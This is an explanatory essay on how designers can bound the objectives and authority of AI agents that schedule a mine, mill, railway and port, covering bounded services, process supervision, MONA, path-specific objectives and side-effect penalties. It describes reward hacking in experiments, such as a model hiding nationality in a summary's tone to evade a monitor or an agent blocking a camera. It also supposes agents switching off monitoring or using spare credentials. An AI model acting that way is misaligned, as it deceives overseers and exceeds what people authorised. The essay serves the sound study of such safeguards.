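When the objective covers everything the agent can affect, wide authority can be the best arrangement. If the part were sound and the agent could skip its maintenance at a cost of only $1,000, the agent could save $4,000 compared with waiting. But if it wrongly judged the part sound, it would lose $55,000. The extra authority therefore pays only if fewer than about 7% of these judgments are wrong.

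### Bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes keeping objectives narrow by building advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent with open-ended goals. LessWrong's *AI Services* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, "produce tomorrow's train timetable by 6 p.m. with one hour of computing" is a request for a service, while "keep increasing the tonnes we ship" is an open-ended goal. The collection could still be extremely capable, because one of its services would be developing new services.

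Drexler's proposal limits a system's task but not its knowledge. A translation system may need to know a lot about the world, but it uses that knowledge only to translate. Likewise, a timetable service could read data from the whole chain and use it only to set timetables.

Drexler also distinguishes advice that is accurate from advice designed to win acceptance. An adviser that is scored on the results it gets gains by steering the client's decision. It has much less reason to do so if it is scored on how well it predicted the results of whichever option the client chose. Suppose an advisory service expects 90,000 tonnes from plan A and 100,000 from plan B, but B carries a serious risk for the mill. If the service is scored on tonnes, it does better when the manager never hears about the risk, but if it is scored on its predictions, including those about the mill, it does worse when it fails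 to report the risk.

Giving a system a narrow output further limits the damage it can do. In a comment on *Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), nostalgebraist describes a model at their work that can only choose which items to show a user, and argues that even if a superhuman system replaced it, not much could go wrong through that output.

One objection is that many owners would pay for an agent that makes money with little supervision. Drexler argues that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. This is plausible for a decision like opening a new mine, where people can deliberate for a few weeks with little loss. It is less convincing for operating decisions, where a ship may lose its berth while the agent waits for a person.

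Bounded services can also interact badly. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, by a Prague group whose core members are Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak, warns that an ecosystem of AI services could develop patterns that act as if they had their own goals. The German solar inverters are a simpler example of the same weakness, since each performed its bounded task correctly. Drexler accepts that the services model reduces the control problem without solving it, and calls for more study of how to prevent agent-like behavior from emerging. A designer who chooses bounded services therefore still has to account for their combined effects.

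### Supervising the process

Developers also have to decide what feedback to train an agent on. Stuhlmüller and Byun's *The spectrum* (Ought, 2022) contrasts two kinds of supervision. Under outcome supervision, developers adjust every part of a system to improve a final result, such as profit. Under process supervision, they judge whether each step is sound before anyone knows the result. Similarly, engineers couldn't rehearse the James Webb Space Telescope's unfolding in space, but they trusted it to work because they understood the modules and the plan.

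An AI business adviser could be trained on outcomes or on process. An outcome-based adviser would learn from returns which product launches and hires look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser would imitate decisions that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, judged good in advance. Developers could also take a middle course, training the adviser to imitate human decisions but letting an opaque forecasting model choose among options that look equally good.

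Stuhlmüller and Byun favor process supervision because it works for tasks whose results take decades to arrive, such as long-range policy, and because it gives the system no outcome measure to game. It requires people to break a long task into short steps that make sense on their own. For a mine, this might mean checking separately whether the agent read the maintenance calendar correctly, estimated the ore's hardness sensibly and gave a good reason for delaying a train.

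The main objection is that competition favors training the whole system end to end. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that developers could almost always do better on any single metric this way. Such training changes what each part does, until nobody can interpret the parts separately. End-to-end systems had already replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. They suggest that a process-based system could stay process-based by rejecting changes that would blur its components' roles, but they admit that this tendency is much weaker than the one toward outcome-based training. Their suggestion also doesn't explain why a company losing customers to an end-to-end rival would keep the rule.

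Process supervision, which gives feedback on each step, sometimes performs better than feedback on the outcome alone. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that it led to significantly better results, even when judged by the final answers. This may not carry over to decisions such as whether to delay a train, which are harder to judge in advance than a step in a proof, because the step is right or wrong regardless of what happens next. A company that can use one good ore-hardness model at ten mines also has a commercial reason to keep that model separate.

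### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns part of this idea into a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behavior its designers don't want. The paper focuses on hacks that need at least two steps, because early steps can undermine the checks on later ones.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action at step i that maximizes

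rᵢ + the expected sum of all later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval:

rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in future, made without seeing its results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps whose value the overseer can recognize.

Suppose an agent first calibrates a scale and then loads trains, with a reward for the tonnes the scale records. Honest calibration earns 1 point of approval now and 5 points for loading later. Setting the scale to read high earns no approval but 9 points later. Ordinary training counts the points from both steps, so it favors cheating by 9 to 6. MONA counts only the approval when training the calibration step, so it favors honesty by 1 to 0. This works even if the overseer doesn't detect the cheating, as long as they see no benefit in a scale that reads high.

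Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

In the first of three experiments on MONA, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, so its code scored well in training and badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but wrote better code.

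In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, which the monitor almost never flagged. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the applicant's debts as very low relative to income. For an otherwise identical English teacher, it stressed how little money was left over. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

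In the third, an agent in a simple grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. Agents with longer planning horizons were more likely to block it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from the data released for a neural-network version. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA, which produced the intended behavior 99.9% of the time.

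### What MONA costs

That last result relied on perfect approval, calculated from a policy already known to be good. Heath replaced it with approval from a trained model, which is closer to what a company would have. The best run showed no cheating but produced the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so too little training probably explains much of the shortfall. The experiment does not settle whether imperfect approval can make an agent both safe and useful.

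The approval must also come before the outcome. In the loan experiment, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made. The cheating returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy. A mining company that approved plans by their results in a good simulator would likewise bring back most of the incentives of ordinary training if the agent's own policy made the later decisions in the simulator.

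MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, so the steps have to be small enough for the overseer to judge. It also excludes good strategies that nobody understands in advance. The standard example is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Go's rules define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. But a surprising schedule that ships more coal may be brilliant, or it may be damaging something outside the objective.

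Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* that this kind of supervision would greatly reduce the performance of very capable AI. An agent trained this way writes each email only to earn its supervisor's approval of that email, without caring what happens afterward, whereas even a lazy employee cares a little about next week's meeting. Byrnes expects such an agent to avoid actions that depend on a lot of project history, unless the supervisor is willing to review that history too. He accepts that the method removes one source of dangerous behavior, but adds that an agent could still learn a long-term goal that happened to fit its training rewards and pursue it later in a new situation.

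*MONA Three Month Later*, a follow-up by MONA's developers, agrees that the method doesn't directly address such goals. It compares MONA to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate one response at a time. That makes the method less unusual than Byrnes's email writer suggests, though a chatbot's single answer needs much less history than a month of scheduling. The follow-up also reports that when training started with an agent that already blocked the camera, MONA made it stop.

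In January 2025, MONA's developers advised against using it on then-current systems, which they considered too weak, and too rarely used for high-stakes work, to warrant it. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable. An agent with access to a mill's controls could be such a case.

### Closing a channel of influence

A company may be happy for an agent to plan far ahead but want to rule out one way of getting results. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) deals with "delicate" parts of the world, such as people's political beliefs, where it is hard to specify what they should be like and easy to do harm by manipulating them. The paper's approach is to remove the agent's incentive to change these beliefs rather than try to reward the right ones.

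To do this, they calculate the value of an action a as

U(a, Z₀)

where Z₀ is how the delicate part would have developed if the agent had taken a default action. The agent gets credit for every effect of its action except those that pass through the delicate part.

In their example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. Under the path-specific objective, the calculation assumes the person stays on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

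A mine could use this approach for a dust monitor near a town. Suppose that taking the monitor offline during a blast would avoid a $50,000 stoppage. If the monitor's readings are treated as the delicate part, the agent calculates the cost of a blast as if the monitor had stayed on, so the $50,000 no longer counts in favor of switching it off. But if sending the technician on the day of the blast happened to save $500 in travel, the agent might still choose that day, and the monitor would be offline during the blast even though the agent had no incentive to disable it.

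The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is unlikely to come to harm when nobody is trying to influence it, a condition Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stability. They tested the method in a simulation of content recommendation, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift but didn't stop it, and didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

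The method also depends on a correct map of cause and effect. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this limitation for this whole kind of analysis in *Agent Incentives*. If the map omitted a link from the agent to the monitor through the site's power supply, the incentive would remain. Over several time steps, experiments alone can't determine the effect along one causal path, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. The simplest assumption is that the delicate part stays as it is now.

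### Charging for side effects

Penalties on side effects deal with the technician's visit more directly, because they apply whether or not the agent gains from the change. The agent maximizes

task reward − λ × (size of the change compared with a baseline)

where λ sets how much each unit of change costs. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) measure the change by how much an action alters the agent's ability to achieve other, unrelated goals, compared with doing nothing. Breaking a vase makes any goal that involves the vase harder to achieve, so it incurs a penalty even if nobody listed vases in advance.

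A penalty on change also discourages useful work. A mine has to move rock, so if the penalty treats all change alike, setting the weight λ too high stops the mine, and setting it too low permits serious damage. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for an agent that already runs the trains, because ships start to queue when it stops.

A designer can answer both objections by using the published schedule as the baseline and penalizing only changes to other departments' plans, though this makes the method less general. Suppose the penalty is $1,000 for each booking the agent moves. The agent would move three bookings to save $12,000 but not to save $2,000. This discourages needless disruption, but one of those bookings might be a safety inspection worth far more than $1,000. Penalties are therefore more useful for many small disturbances than for a few serious ones.

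### The case for a broad objective

All these methods restrict the agent, but an agent that ignores its neighbors will eventually harm them. In Germany and Texas, simple controllers and ordinary companies harmed their neighbors while following sensible local rules. A capable agent would search harder for savings and so find more that come at a neighbor's expense. An agent whose objective includes the neighbor's costs at least has a reason to avoid harm that nobody thought to prohibit, and to warn someone about it.

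Demski and Garrabrant's essay, which MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) also published, gives the example of an agent that builds houses. It shouldn't create a sub-agent whose only goal is to build stairs, because stairs are useful only as part of a house. They argue that subgoals need to "point back" to the main goal. In a comment on the essay, Davidmanheim says that a medical AI whose only objective was accurate estimates would keep giving patients a treatment with uncertain effects, because it would learn the most that way.

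Demski and Garrabrant also explain why this is hard to fix. A stair-builder given the whole goal of building a house would be a second house-builder, so dividing up the work would simplify nothing. A stair-builder with a simpler goal might learn to convince the house-builder that the stairs were good instead of building good stairs. Rohin Shah replies in the comments that people often pursue subgoals safely by limiting their time or methods. While writing a post, Shah doesn't keep checking it against larger aims in life, but also doesn't polish every word forever.

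For an industrial agent, a reasonable compromise is to include the main costs to neighboring subsystems in its objective while keeping its authority narrow. The agent doesn't need to model the whole system if the system's operator tells it how much each unit of a shared resource is worth. But the evidence for this arrangement comes mainly from simulated controllers that could only move their own valves. An AI agent that can write messages may find other ways to affect a neighbor such as a mill, so the limits on its authority should also cover its communications.

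### What developers tell their models about scope

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). Its rules for autonomous work call for an agreed scope that covers which subgoals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, what access it may use and when it must stop to ask. The scope must also include a time limit or something similar. If the model needs a new subgoal, it should explain why and ask for confirmation.

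OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. Agents need this discretion to be useful, since nobody spells out every step. But an agent with this discretion can also assume it has permission that nobody gave.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on the example of a conscientious professional, who stays within the scope of what others have asked and authorized. It asks Claude to raise concerns while respecting the final decision of the people it works for, and to be especially careful before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. If Claude can't finish a task within its limits, it should report that rather than get around a safeguard, and it should be wary of concluding that a safeguard doesn't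 apply to its case.

Both documents give an AI agent a fairly broad concern for consequences but limited authority. They describe intended behavior, but a company deploying an agent also needs to know how often the agent departs from it.

### When an agent exceeds its authority

Suppose a manager asks a scheduling agent to produce its plans faster, and a monitoring program that checks every change adds ten minutes to each plan. The request doesn't mention the program, so the agent could take this as permission to switch it off, even though the manager never agreed to lose the monitoring.

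A company can estimate how often an agent oversteps by trying it in a sandbox, a closed test environment. The testers might tell the agent which accounts it may use, leave a spare password within reach, and count how often it uses the password anyway. An agent that did so in only 3% of tests would still have a 26% chance of doing so at least once in ten such opportunities, if they are independent. At a rate of 0.3%, the chance would be 3%.

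The measured rate may not apply to ordinary work, where spare passwords are probably rarer. An agent may also behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested.

A broader objective might not protect the monitoring program, because an agent that weighs monitoring against finishing its task may decide that the task is worth more. It is safer to give the agent no account that can change its monitoring, so that a misread instruction cannot affect it. Operators should also remove spare credentials before the agent starts work.

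### A specification from pit to port

The table sets out a possible starting point for an agent that schedules a mine, a mill, a railway and a port. The amounts are illustrative.

| Setting | At the start | Evidence that would justify widening it |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Delivered tonnes, energy, wear on equipment, waiting trains and ships, and a charge for dust and noise | A review finds that its plans noticeably raise a cost it doesn't count, and someone can measure that cost |
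| How far ahead it looks | 14 days, with a value for the stock left at the end | Its plans repeatedly push costs past day 14, and reviewers can still follow a longer plan |
| What it reads | Stockpiles, ore hardness, train positions, and maintenance and shipping calendars, all read-only | In a trial, the new data improves its plans and reveals nothing it shouldn't use |
| What it decides | Truck assignments, and train delays of up to 30 minutes, with a total cost limit of $20,000 per shift | A long enough clean record that includes bad days, and drills in which staff take over in time |
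| What it only recommends | Mill feed rate, maintenance dates, blast times and the order of ships | Accurate forecasts for accepted and rejected options, and a way to reverse a mistake before it does damage |
| What it may never touch | Safety shutdowns, sensor calibration, minimum stocks, protected areas, its own logs, monitoring and permissions, and anyone else's credentials | Nothing in its own record. Only the people responsible for each safeguard can change it, after an independent review |

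The cost limit applies to the whole shift because an agent could otherwise split a $100,000 change into ten smaller ones. Access controls outside the agent should enforce the last row. An instruction such as "clear anything that is slowing the schedule down" sets a task but never extends the agent's authority, which requires a written change from a named owner.

The specification combines several of the methods above. Each recommendation lists a few options, including changing nothing, with their expected costs. The company scores the agent on the accuracy of these cost forecasts, not on how often managers accept its advice. If the company trains the agent further, managers rate its recommendations before they know the results. The company also deducts a small amount from the agent's score for every booking it moves.

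How much evidence the company needs depends on how much harm a mistake can do. After n decisions without a harmful mistake, it can be 95% confident that the rate of such mistakes is below about 3/n, provided that future conditions resemble past ones. To show a rate below one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 decisions without a harmful mistake. At 600 truck assignments a day, that takes five days, though five dry days barely test how the agent would handle a flood. At six trains a day, it takes 500 days. A short train delay is easy to fix, so the company might accept a rate of one in 100, which requires only 300 decisions, or 50 days.

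At five maintenance dates a week, accumulating 3,000 decisions would take more than 11 years, and the mine will have changed long before then. The agent should therefore only recommend maintenance dates unless the company can replay many past cases or make mistakes much easier to reverse. The company should also test whether its managers reject deliberately bad recommendations, as it would test an operator's veto.

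Suppose the crusher then breaks down for eight hours. The mill grinds 85,000 tonnes a day, or about 3,540 an hour, and the stockpile holds 30,000 tonnes, with a minimum of 12,000. The agent reassigns the trucks and delays one train by 20 minutes on its own authority. It can't lower the minimum, so at full speed the mill can run for about five hours and then has to stop for three.

The agent finds that the mill has six hours of maintenance planned for Thursday. If the fitters did that work during the breakdown, the mill would run for only two hours today but would not have to stop on Thursday. Over the week, it would gain about three hours of grinding, or about 10,000 tonnes, and the stockpile would stay at nearly 23,000 tonnes. The agent sends the mill manager both this option and the existing plan, with the cost of each. The manager, who knows that two of the fitters have just finished a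 night shift, can refuse.
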